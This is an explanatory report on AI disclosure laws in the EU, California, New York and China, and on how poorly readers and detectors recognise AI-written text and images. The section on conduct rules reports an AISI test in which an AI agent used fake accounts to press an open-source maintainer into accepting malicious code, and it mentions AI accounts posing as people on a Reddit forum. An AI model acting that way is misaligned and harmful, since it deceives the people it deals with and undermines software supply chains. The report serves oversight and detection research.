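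The guidelines give no percentage for "almost no doubt". A provider could measure how much doubt there is by letting people from the foreseeable audience use the system without a notice, then asking them who or what they had been talking to. Asking them beforehand to look out for AI would probably make the system seem more obvious than it is, as the small study by Kober and colleagues suggests.

### Whose experience sets the standard

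An average can hide the people who most need a notice. For example, nine out of ten people in a chatbot's audience might use AI regularly, and 99% of them might realise that they are talking to a machine, compared with only 70% of the rest. Overall, 96% of the audience would realise it, which sounds close to obvious, but about three-quarters of those who didn't would be people who don't use AI regularly.

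Suppose that a year later the inexperienced group has shrunk to a twentieth of the audience. The overall figure rises to about 97.5%, though nobody in either group has become better at recognising AI. A test based on the average would therefore make it easier to omit the notice as AI use spreads, while the people who still need it are just as likely to be misled.

The European Commission partly prevents this by denying providers the exception when the general public can use a system and that public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that the system is AI. This goes further than lowering the standard for the average person, and it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the law, which refers to a single reasonably observant person. A provider facing a fine might well challenge it in court.

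Age and disability are also imperfect stand-ins for inexperience with AI. Older people did worse in Kim and Kim's portrait test, but many people who aren't usually considered vulnerable are poor at recognising AI too, including the professional writers among Russell's non-experts. The guidelines do tell providers to consider how much their audience knows about AI, which is more relevant than age or disability.

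The people who decide whether it is obvious that a chatbot is AI are among the least suited to judge. A company's engineers know what their chatbot is and have read thousands of its replies, so they can't see it as a first-time user would. Even in good faith, they can overestimate what that user will notice.

### A different test for deepfakes

An image, video or recording is a deepfake if it resembles something that exists, or plausibly could, and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission does not apply an average-person standard here, and says it may be enough that the content would mislead one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or people who know little about AI. A video that most adults would recognize as fake may therefore need a label if its maker can expect children to see it.

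Some AI-generated content is too absurd to need disclosure. The guidelines' examples are a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. Disclosure is needed for an invented but realistic person, and for a product that looks better in an AI-generated advertisement than in real life.

Under the rule for text, AI-written work can go unlabelled if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone has taken editorial responsibility, regardless of whether it looks AI-written. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly checked it, but a website that publishes the same article unchecked has to disclose its origin. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to have somebody answer for errors, but readers can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text.

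The duty to mark AI output so that software can detect it doesn't depend on whether people can tell that output from human work. Readers can't see the mark without a tool, so deployers can't use it in place of a visible label on a deepfake.

The EU's voluntary code of practice covers these marks and labels, but not the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A chatbot company that signs the code therefore gets no extra certainty about what counts as obvious, and has to work that out from the guidelines. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

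### California, New York and China

California has two laws that approach the problem differently. The first, a bot law in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. Liability depends on the operator's intent, so it doesn't matter how many people would have recognised the bot. But the AI accounts on r/changemyview weren't selling anything and mostly weren't arguing about elections, so a law like this probably wouldn't have covered most of what they did.

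The companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. As enacted, it requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI even if a reasonable person would not be misled.

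SB 243 is worded much like Article 50 but reverses the default. In the EU, a provider must give notice unless it can show that the use of AI is obvious. In California, an adult is entitled to notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, so in a doubtful case the operator can argue that it doesn't have to disclose. Doubtful cases may be common. If a chatbot fools a third of adults, one court could decide that a reasonable person would not be misled, and another could decide that a risk of that size is enough to require notice.

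New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be misled.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, come closest to requiring a label on everything. Providers have to put hidden labels in the metadata of files their systems generate. They also have to add labels people can see or hear to several kinds of output, including simulated conversation, cloned voices and synthetic faces. The duty to add visible labels comes from a 2023 regulation on services that "may cause confusion" among the public, so it still partly depends on an assumption about what people notice. But regulators listed the kinds of service in advance, which leaves companies much less to judge.

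| | When people must be told | Whose perception matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU, interactive AI | Always, unless it is obvious | An average member of the foreseeable audience |
| EU, deepfakes | When the content would falsely appear authentic | Any substantial part of the foreseeable audience |
| California, bot law | When the operator means to deceive for a sale or a vote | Nobody's |
| California, SB 243 | When a person would be misled, and always for known minors | A reasonable person |
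| New York, AI companions | Always | Nobody's |
| China, visible labels | For listed services that may cause confusion | The public, as judged by regulators |

China also gives online platforms a larger role than the EU does. Platforms there must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell users when content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. In the EU, a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, and the European Commission merely encourages it to preserve any labels on that content.

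### Is the exception worth having?

The main argument for exempting obvious AI from disclosure is that people who see needless notices learn to ignore the useful ones. Web designers call this banner blindness, and the guidelines mention it as a reason to keep disclosures proportionate. A programmer who has to dismiss "You are interacting with an AI system" each time a coding tool opens learns that such messages are safe to ignore, and may then ignore one on a stranger's profile.

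Research on computer security supports part of this argument. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed apps that displayed warnings about privacy permissions. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings looked different each time.

The results on security warnings may not carry over exactly to AI disclosure, because a security warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, whereas a line at the top of a chat can be skimmed or missed. The results also suggest varying notices rather than leaving them out, but this conflicts with regulators' aim of having standard labels that everyone recognises. The EU's optional icon for AI content will look the same everywhere, which makes it easy to learn but probably also easy to overlook once it is familiar.

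The case against the exception is that a missing notice can leave somebody confiding in a machine, or taking financial advice from it, believing it is a person, while an unnecessary notice takes only a second to read. The provider also has a commercial reason to decide that no notice is needed, and its decision can go out of date when it gives the chatbot a better voice or a human-looking profile picture.

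As the Commission reads it, the exception does little harm, because it applies mostly where the setting already makes it clear that people are dealing with AI. It probably does little good either, because dropping the notice from professional coding tools won't noticeably reduce the number of labels people see in a day. Labels on content carry a greater risk of overload. Article 50 requires a disclosure for each deepfake and each unreviewed AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, and people may scroll past dozens of these labels in an hour.

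### Do labels work?

A label can fail because people don't notice it, don't remember it, or don't change their minds because of it. Zhu and Molnar's participants clearly noticed that a chatbot had written Alex's email, because it ruined their opinion of Alex. But the researchers had told them this plainly as part of the task. The participants in Metzger and colleagues' pub-quiz experiment, who saw the source only on the page, hardly remembered it.

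Even a label that people notice and believe may not change how much a message persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the message changed opinions by about the same amount in every group.

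This isn't necessarily a failure, because the label is meant to tell people where an argument came from, and a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it. A more worrying result comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), in which Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had read and believed a specific warning that the video was fake. Here the video's origin should have changed their judgment, because a fabricated confession is not evidence of guilt.

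Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. People seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. An EU label doesn't distinguish true content from false either, so a publisher of accurate AI-written text may lose some of its readers' trust by obeying the law.

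### What people infer from a missing label

If some AI content carries a label, people may conclude that everything else is authentic. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with fact-checking in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, probably because a missing warning could then mean that nobody had checked the headline.

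Those headlines were about truth, and the effect may differ for AI labels. But the inference is partly reasonable. Suppose 40% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated. If half of the AI-generated pictures are labelled, 25% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. If 90% are labelled, that share falls to about 6%. A missing label is therefore some evidence that a picture is real, and that evidence gets stronger as more people comply.

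But the remaining 6% aren't a random sample. Companies that follow the rules will label their advertisements and training videos, while a fraudster who has faked a chief executive's voice won't. So as labelling spreads, unlabelled fakes become rarer, but a larger share of them are meant to deceive, and they reach people who have learned to trust unlabelled content.

Article 50 also leaves a lot of AI content legally unlabelled. The European Commission confirms that someone who makes a deepfake for private reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, unless they regularly earn money that way. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026 either, except for public-interest texts published after that date. And if a person uses a chatbot to write a message and then sends it, the chatbot's provider doesn't have to inform the recipient, because the recipient isn't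 interacting with the AI directly.

That last gap covers everyday messages like those in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, where people seem least likely to think of AI. The EU's rules give recipients no right to know whether it was used. Exempting private letters is reasonable, because a duty to disclose every use of a writing aid would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. But EU citizens who assume that the law requires a notice whenever AI is used will be wrong about much of their correspondence.

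The duty would apply to accounts like those on r/changemyview if a company ran them in the EU today, because the guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that must be disclosed. Having an employee check each comment, as a researcher did in the Zurich experiment, would not necessarily exempt the company. The European Commission accepts human review only if people properly review the replies and send them as the main party to the conversation. A quick check for harmful content before a comment is posted automatically is unlikely to qualify.

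### Reminders every three hours

Some laws require operators of companion chatbots to repeat the notice. SB 243 requires them to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and to suggest a break. New York requires a similar reminder for users of all ages, but not the suggestion. The EU sets no interval. According to the European Commission, one prominent notice is usually enough, but providers will probably need to repeat it when users are vulnerable, may become emotionally dependent or are seeking advice on matters such as health and money. A chatbot also has to disclose what it is when somebody asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused.

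A three-hour interval will miss a lot of heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every morning and again every evening spends 21 hours a week with it, but may never reach three hours of continuous conversation. Having the chatbot answer questions about what it is seems better aimed, because users get the information when they want it.

One purpose of reminders could be to correct a false belief that the chatbot is human. Kleinert and colleagues' experiments on closeness suggest that this belief matters. But a clear notice at the start would correct it, and people who have chosen to download a companion app rarely need to be told again.

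The other purpose is to loosen an attachment that the user formed while knowing the companion was artificial. It is unclear why repeating that fact would help. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that it could even do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. For someone who is isolated and distressed, a message that their only confidant isn't real could deepen the loneliness that led them to it, when they are least able to cope.

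This argument rests on research into related subjects, and no one has tested it by randomly giving reminders to some users of AI companions and not others. It may also apply to only a small group. A teenager who is losing sleep to a chatbot might benefit from being interrupted, whatever the message says. If so, the suggestion to take a break would be the useful part of California's reminder. A trial could test this by giving some users only the suggestion, some only the statement about AI and some neither, then comparing their time online and their distress over several months. Operators already run similar experiments to increase use, so they could easily run this one.

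### Why honest disclosure is a bad bargain

Disclosure laws work against a strong incentive to hide AI use, because people think less of senders who admit to it. Senders who hide it avoid that judgment unless somebody finds out.

Being caught hiding AI use probably harms people more than admitting it, but hiding it is still in their interest if the chance of discovery is low enough. If that chance were 6%, the upper estimate of people's suspicion in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, discovery would have to do about 17 times as much harm as admission before disclosure became the better choice.

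Companies also have a reason to avoid disclosure, because it can reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call. Disclosing later reduced purchases less, but Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the first interaction.

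The chatbot made the same offer whether or not it disclosed that it was a machine, so disclosure didn't protect the customers who refused from a worse deal. They may have disliked dealing with a machine, which is their right, or expected it to be incompetent. A company that obeys the law could lose most of its sales to one that doesn't. A fine of 3% of turnover can outweigh the gain from breaking the law only if regulators find the offenders, and regulators can't rely on complaints from customers who never realised they had spoken to a machine.

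Exposure to AI might eventually weaken the incentive to hide its use. Prior experience with AI reduced the effect of disclosure in Luo and colleagues' study, and heavy users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments judged Alex slightly less harshly. If using AI for a cover letter seemed as ordinary as using a spell-checker, people would have little reason to hide it. But so far, most of the penalty for disclosing AI use remains.

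## Can oversight rely on people noticing that a machine is involved?

When nobody discloses the use of AI, institutions often depend on someone noticing it. Journal editors count on reviewers to catch invented research, and have to judge whether a reviewer has read the paper. Admissions officers treat personal statements as evidence of character. Teachers, forum moderators, volunteers who maintain open-source software (code that anyone can use and propose changes to), courts and refund departments have similar problems. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) mentions customers who allegedly sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness.

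These people don't all need to know the same thing. Authorship itself matters to a teacher, who wants to know whether the student did the work. A refund clerk wants to know whether the vase is broken, and cares about AI only because a fake picture suggests the vase is intact.

### Professional readers

Professionals have done little better than guessing in most tests. The 17 medical-school application readers in *Death of the Personal Statement* (2026) were right about an essay's author 56% of the time. According to Ramos, 20 experienced surgeons who judged full-length manuscripts in their own field managed 54%. In the same review, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones (a d′ of about 0.5), and 21 security professionals were right about 57% of phishing-related items.

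Yet *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 97% and 99% for two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course. In *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements Generated by GPT 4*, four faculty members who read applications for hospital training posts had an accuracy between these results and the earlier ones.

| Applications to | Readers | Statements per reader | How the AI statements came about | Accuracy |
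|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school | 17 | About 19 | ChatGPT worked from summaries of real essays | 56% |
| Hospital training posts | 4 | 100 | GPT-4 worked from applicants' CVs, with repeated prompting | 75% |
| Physical therapy course | 2 | 100 | Google's Gemini wrote them | 97% and 99% |

The number of statements may explain part of the spread. Someone who reads 50 statements by Gemini can notice repeated phrases, but someone who reads 19 essays, only some of them by ChatGPT, has little chance to. The faculty members' accuracy rose with experience, which is consistent with this explanation. But people in other experiments judged dozens of items without feedback and didn't improve, so it can't be the whole explanation.

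The source material probably mattered too. ChatGPT's medical-school essays contained real applicants' experiences, so readers couldn't catch them by looking for vague or implausible life stories. The physical therapy raters compared Gemini's statements with those of people who had applied but not enrolled. If some of those were weak, the raters may have recognized Gemini's statements by their polish alone.

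The medical-school readers also tended to credit the better essays to humans. This misled them, because they gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks on average (5.02 out of 7, against 4.67). Ramos notes that evaluators in the surgeons' study often preferred the AI texts as well. Expertise may make this mistake more likely, because experts know what a good manuscript looks like and AI can now produce one.

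The 97% and 99% are real achievements, but two raters can't show what an ordinary admissions office would manage.

All of these people knew they were looking for AI. In *Artificial intelligence as author*, Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025) sent 14 experienced journal reviewers a paper on cardiac arrest. GPT-4o had written the paper and invented its data on about 1,000 patients. These reviewers had also heard beforehand that the author might be an AI, but 11 of them said afterwards that they hadn't noticed. The experiment included no human-written paper, so it can't show whether the other three recognized AI writing or were just suspicious.

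### Photographs offered as evidence

Tan and colleagues tested people on pictures like those submitted in small civil disputes, such as photos of dented cars, cracked screens and receipts. Each of 136 adults judged ten real photographs and ten AI-generated pictures. The generated pictures came from a set that six image generators had made using descriptions of real photographs. The participants had no forensic or legal training, so the results apply more to customers and refund clerks than to judges.

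They caught 65.4% of the synthetic pictures and mistook 35.8% of the real ones for synthetic, which gives a d′ of about 0.76. A refund clerk who screened customers' photos with these error rates would turn away more than a third of honest customers.

People were poor at telling real pictures from those made by the two best generators, but they did better than chance. Their d′, which is zero when people can't tell the two apart, was about 0.33 for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 0.39 for Flux-2-Max. Tan and colleagues describe this performance as indistinguishable from chance because people caught only 48.5% of Gemini's pictures and 51.0% of Flux's. That is too pessimistic, because people mistook real pictures for generated ones less often than they caught generated ones.

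The kind of evidence changed the kind of mistake. People rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases, warping or misaligned print, all of which are normal on cheap thermal paper. With damaged electronics they were more trusting, and missed 43.1% of the fakes. (Almost all the written reasons were in Chinese. If many of the receipts came from other countries, unfamiliarity may have added to the suspicion.)

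Slower answers were not more accurate. People were right 72% of the time on their fastest fifth of answers, which typically took 12 seconds, and 61% of the time on their slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Hard pictures probably take longer, so this doesn't mean that haste helps, but a clerk who looks at a photograph long and carefully can still misjudge it.

Besides looking at the picture, a real court can hear witnesses, examine the object and ask who has handled the file, none of which the participants could do.

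### What an accusation is worth

Even a very good reader's accusations can be wrong nearly half the time if AI items are rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an item is AI, once a reader has called it AI:

chance of AI = (share of AI × hit rate) ÷ (share of AI × hit rate + share of human × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays. The frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' experiment caught 92.7% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 4% of human ones. A reader that accurate would flag about 46 AI essays and 38 human ones, so about 55% of the flagged essays would be AI-written. The other participants caught 56.7% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 51.7% of human ones. A reader like them would flag about 28 AI essays and 491 human ones, so only about 5% of the flagged essays would be AI-written, about the same as if the reader had picked essays at random.

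| Share of items that are AI | Accusations that are right, frequent AI users | Accusations that are right, other readers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 12% | 76% | 13% |
| 20% | 85% | 22% |
| 50% | 96% | 52% |

Peer review is probably in the middle of the table. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites estimates that AI generated about 12% of the reviews for the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025, and about 20% of those for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Such estimates come from classifiers and depend on what counts as AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that its percentages cover reviews with strong signs of AI and little human editing, so they probably miss many that people wrote with AI's help.

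Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on 1,000 medical school personal statements from each of two application years (*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*). It flagged 2.7% from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, and 12.3% from 2023–24. If the 2.7% were false alarms and the detector caught nearly all the AI statements, the true share in 2023–24 was around 10%, and it may well be higher now.

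If 5% of essays were AI-written, a university that wanted 95% of its accusations to be right would need a reader who wrongly flagged no more than about one in 400 human essays. Showing that a reader met that standard would take roughly 1,200 human essays without a single false alarm. None of the tests of professional readers described here was nearly that large.

A reader's verdict of "AI" can still be useful. If a skilled reader's verdict raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 5% to 55%, that is a good reason to ask the student about it, but far too weak a basis for failing the student. Any further evidence has to be independent of that verdict. A colleague who dislikes the same phrases adds much less than a conversation in which the student can't explain the essay's argument.

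### Panels and crowds

Several readers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If five readers were each right 56% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 61% of the time. Readers who all believe that good essays are written by humans would gain even less, because the same essays would fool them.

Russell's five frequent AI users did use different clues, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles, the best human result in any of these studies. In practice, a university would have to find such people, keep them up to date and have all five read every doubtful essay. The test also included only about 150 human articles, too few to rule out the possibility that the panel wrongly flags 2% of human writing. If it did, and 5% of the essays it read were AI-written, more than a quarter of its accusations would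 be wrong.

Crowds are easier to assemble, but the members of r/RealOrAI were right about only 72% of items and mistook a third of the real ones for AI. A school also can't post a student's essay on Reddit, and an insurer can't post a customer's photographs of her kitchen there.

### Detection software

Detection software often beats readers on the same text. ZeroGPT, a free detector, correctly classified 91% of the medical-school essays as human or AI-written, while readers scored 56%. *Death of the Personal Statement* nevertheless rejects ZeroGPT for admissions because it flagged too many human essays as AI-written. In *An exploratory study on the effectiveness of AI detection tools* (2026), the detector Copyleaks gave AI-written articles on oral and maxillofacial surgery an average score of 99.6 out of 100. This result can't be compared directly with the surgeons' 54% on manuscripts in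 the same specialty, because Copyleaks was tested on different texts and an average score isn't a share of correct verdicts.

Results this good don't reliably carry over to other material. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* summarises a biomedical study in which detectors including ZeroGPT and GPTZero misclassified 82.8% of AI-written peer reviews as human. An editor who chose ZeroGPT for its success with admissions essays could miss most AI-written reviews.

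Spies and colleagues advise against using detectors on individual applications. If GPTZero's false-alarm rate stayed at 2.7%, about a fifth of the statements it flagged in 2023–24 were written by humans. It also gave essays by applicants who weren't US citizens a lower probability of being human-written. Those applicants may have used AI more, or the detector may misclassify text by people writing in a second language. An admissions office can't tell which from the score, and the second would be a serious injustice.

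Peer review has a further difficulty, because a reviewer may form an honest judgement and then have a chatbot tidy the English. An editor who looks for AI prose will accuse this reviewer along with one who had a chatbot write the whole review. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that compares the claims in reviews as well as their style. AI reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points, whereas human reviews differ more, even after AI has polished their prose. The detector mistook fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews for fully AI-generated ones.

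An editor could use the same idea by asking a chatbot for a few reviews of the paper and checking whether the suspicious review raises the same objections. This might be more informative than looking for words that chatbots favour, although two competent human reviewers may also notice the same obvious flaw.

Newer ways of producing reviews remain a problem for such software. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) tested a detector on 5,430 reviews from several disciplines, which people and AI had produced in many ways. Training the detector against a second model that generated deliberately difficult reviews raised its macro-F1 (a score averaged across categories, with a maximum of 100%) from 70.5% to 82.4%. The detector still made a fair number of mistakes after this training.

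Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose chatbots that accept images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on real and synthetic photographs. None of the chatbots called any of the 200 real photographs synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and just 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Three specialised detectors did far worse, with the best catching 9.2% of the fakes. All three dated from 2023 or earlier, so their results are little evidence of how well the best commercial detectors work now.

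A chatbot's "synthetic" verdict on a photograph is therefore strong evidence, but its "real" verdict is weak. If 5% of submitted pictures came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and the rest were real, a "real" verdict would lower the chance of a fake only from 5% to 4.7%. The "synthetic" verdict also needs some caution, because a chatbot that raised no false alarms on 200 real photographs could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At that rate, if 5% of pictures were fake and the chatbot caught 44% of them, about four in ten "synthetic" verdicts would be wrong.

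Asking several chatbots helps less than one might expect because they often miss the same fakes. All four missed 38.8% of them, compared with about 10% if their mistakes had been independent. People made rather different mistakes. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve them together, while all four chatbots confidently judged it real.

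Tan and colleagues therefore recommend combining people with software. The human majority was right and most of the chatbots were wrong on 18.8% of images, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. However, participants made only about 1,300 judgements on the 1,200 synthetic pictures, so the human "majority" was often one person. Even when either the person or the software is right, a refund clerk who disagrees with the software still has to decide which of them to believe.

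### Where an item came from

Provenance checks trace an item's origin without relying on how it looks. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed record of a file's history, while Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself. A valid record can show that an image came from a particular generator or camera.

Tan and colleagues recommend this approach but didn't measure how often it would settle a dispute. Its main weakness is that fakes can lack a mark. Some commercial generators don't add one, people can run open-weight generators on their own computers without one, and a determined forger can remove one. The EU's new marking duty should make marks more common among companies that obey it. But many genuine photographs also have no record, so a court that treated a missing record as proof of fakery would wrong many honest people.

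For essays, the closest equivalent is a history of drafts. It is better evidence than a teacher's impression of the prose, but it favours people who knew they would need to keep their drafts.

Identity checks establish that a real person is responsible for an account. They could make it much harder to run accounts for dozens of invented people, as the Zurich researchers did on r/changemyview. They can't show who wrote a comment, because a verified person can paste in a chatbot's text, and a criminal can borrow or buy someone else's identity. They may also deprive a forum of posts it values, since someone who wants to discuss an abusive marriage may not post if she first has to upload her passport.

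It is unclear how many AI-run accounts such checks would stop. A platform could find out by having a team try to register some, then recording how many got through and how much each one cost. It should also count the genuine users who gave up on the checks.

### Rules about conduct

A reviewer can sometimes stop a harmful AI without realising it is an AI. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent used fake accounts to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer noticed and rejected the code, and a member of the public also suspected it, but AISI's *Incident Report* doesn't mention anyone recognising the accounts as AI.

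The refusal worked because malicious code is unacceptable from anybody. A rule that every change needs a proper review, however many friendly strangers vouch for it, doesn't depend on the maintainer spotting chatbots, though the maintainer still needs the skill to spot malicious code and the time to look for it. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

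The experiment with the invented cardiac arrest study supports the same conclusion. Acting as peer reviewers, 6 of the 14 rejected the paper, twice as many as noticed the AI. Öztürk and colleagues don't report why they rejected it, and some of the 6 may have been among the 3 who noticed. The other 8 asked for revisions, so they were still willing to consider a study whose patients didn't exist. A call to the hospital named in the paper would have shown that the data were made up, whether by a chatbot or a dishonest doctor.

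Rules that don't depend on detecting AI work best when they require something checkable, such as raw data, a broken vase or a witness who can answer questions. These rules also catch human fraud.

The main weakness of checking content is that sometimes the only thing wrong with an item is its origin. A student who hands in an excellent chatbot essay has learned little, and checking the essay's facts won't reveal this. The better remedy is to change the task, for example by having students write under supervision or defend their work aloud. Admissions offices could likewise give personal statements less weight. Ramos argues that they should value a statement only for verifiable information about what the candidate has done, since applicants with money have always been able to pay for better prose.

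Volume is another problem. If AI lets one person submit a hundred plausible bug reports in a day, a maintainer who examines each on its merits will have no time for other work. Limiting how much a new account may submit would help, again without anyone having to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a report.

### What training can add

Training can make readers somewhat better at spotting fakes, but when fakes are rare, most of their accusations would still be wrong. In the half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts, d′ rose by 0.36. If the participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment gained as much, from 0.76 to 1.12, and had no bias towards either answer, the share of their accusations that were correct would rise from about 9% to 12% with 5% fakes, and from about 65% to 71% with 50% fakes.

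Lessons might do more good by teaching people what real items look like. The participants who rejected genuine receipts noticed the creases and crooked print but mistook them for signs of AI. A refund clerk could learn from a few dozen real receipts that such flaws are normal. This would cut false alarms, which matter most when fakes are rare, though nobody seems to have tested such a lesson on receipts.

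Everyday exposure to AI is a poor guide to whether someone can detect it. Ramos reports that in the picture experiment by Högemann and colleagues, neither using AI tools nor working in the media made a significant difference to detection. Editing AI prose may be an exception, but employers shouldn't assume that staff who chat with an AI every day are qualified to judge whether students have used one.

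None of the experiments described here followed people for months, so it is unclear how often training needs renewing. New generators probably matter more than forgetting. One of Russell's experts, who had no warning that anything had changed, missed most of o1-Pro's articles. A yearly course therefore looks too infrequent. A sensible schedule would add a short session with fresh examples whenever a widely used generator gets a major update, which currently happens every few months.

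Institutions could also mix known AI and human items into a reader's ordinary work and reveal the answers afterwards, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. This would give readers feedback on current generators, remind them that AI is a possibility, and show the institution whose judgement to trust. But measuring a reader's accuracy would take many items. A reader who wrongly flagged 4 of 100 human essays could have an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%. If 5% of essays were AI-written and the reader caught 92.7% of them, roughly three-quarters of the reader's accusations would be correct at the lower rate, but only a third at the higher one.
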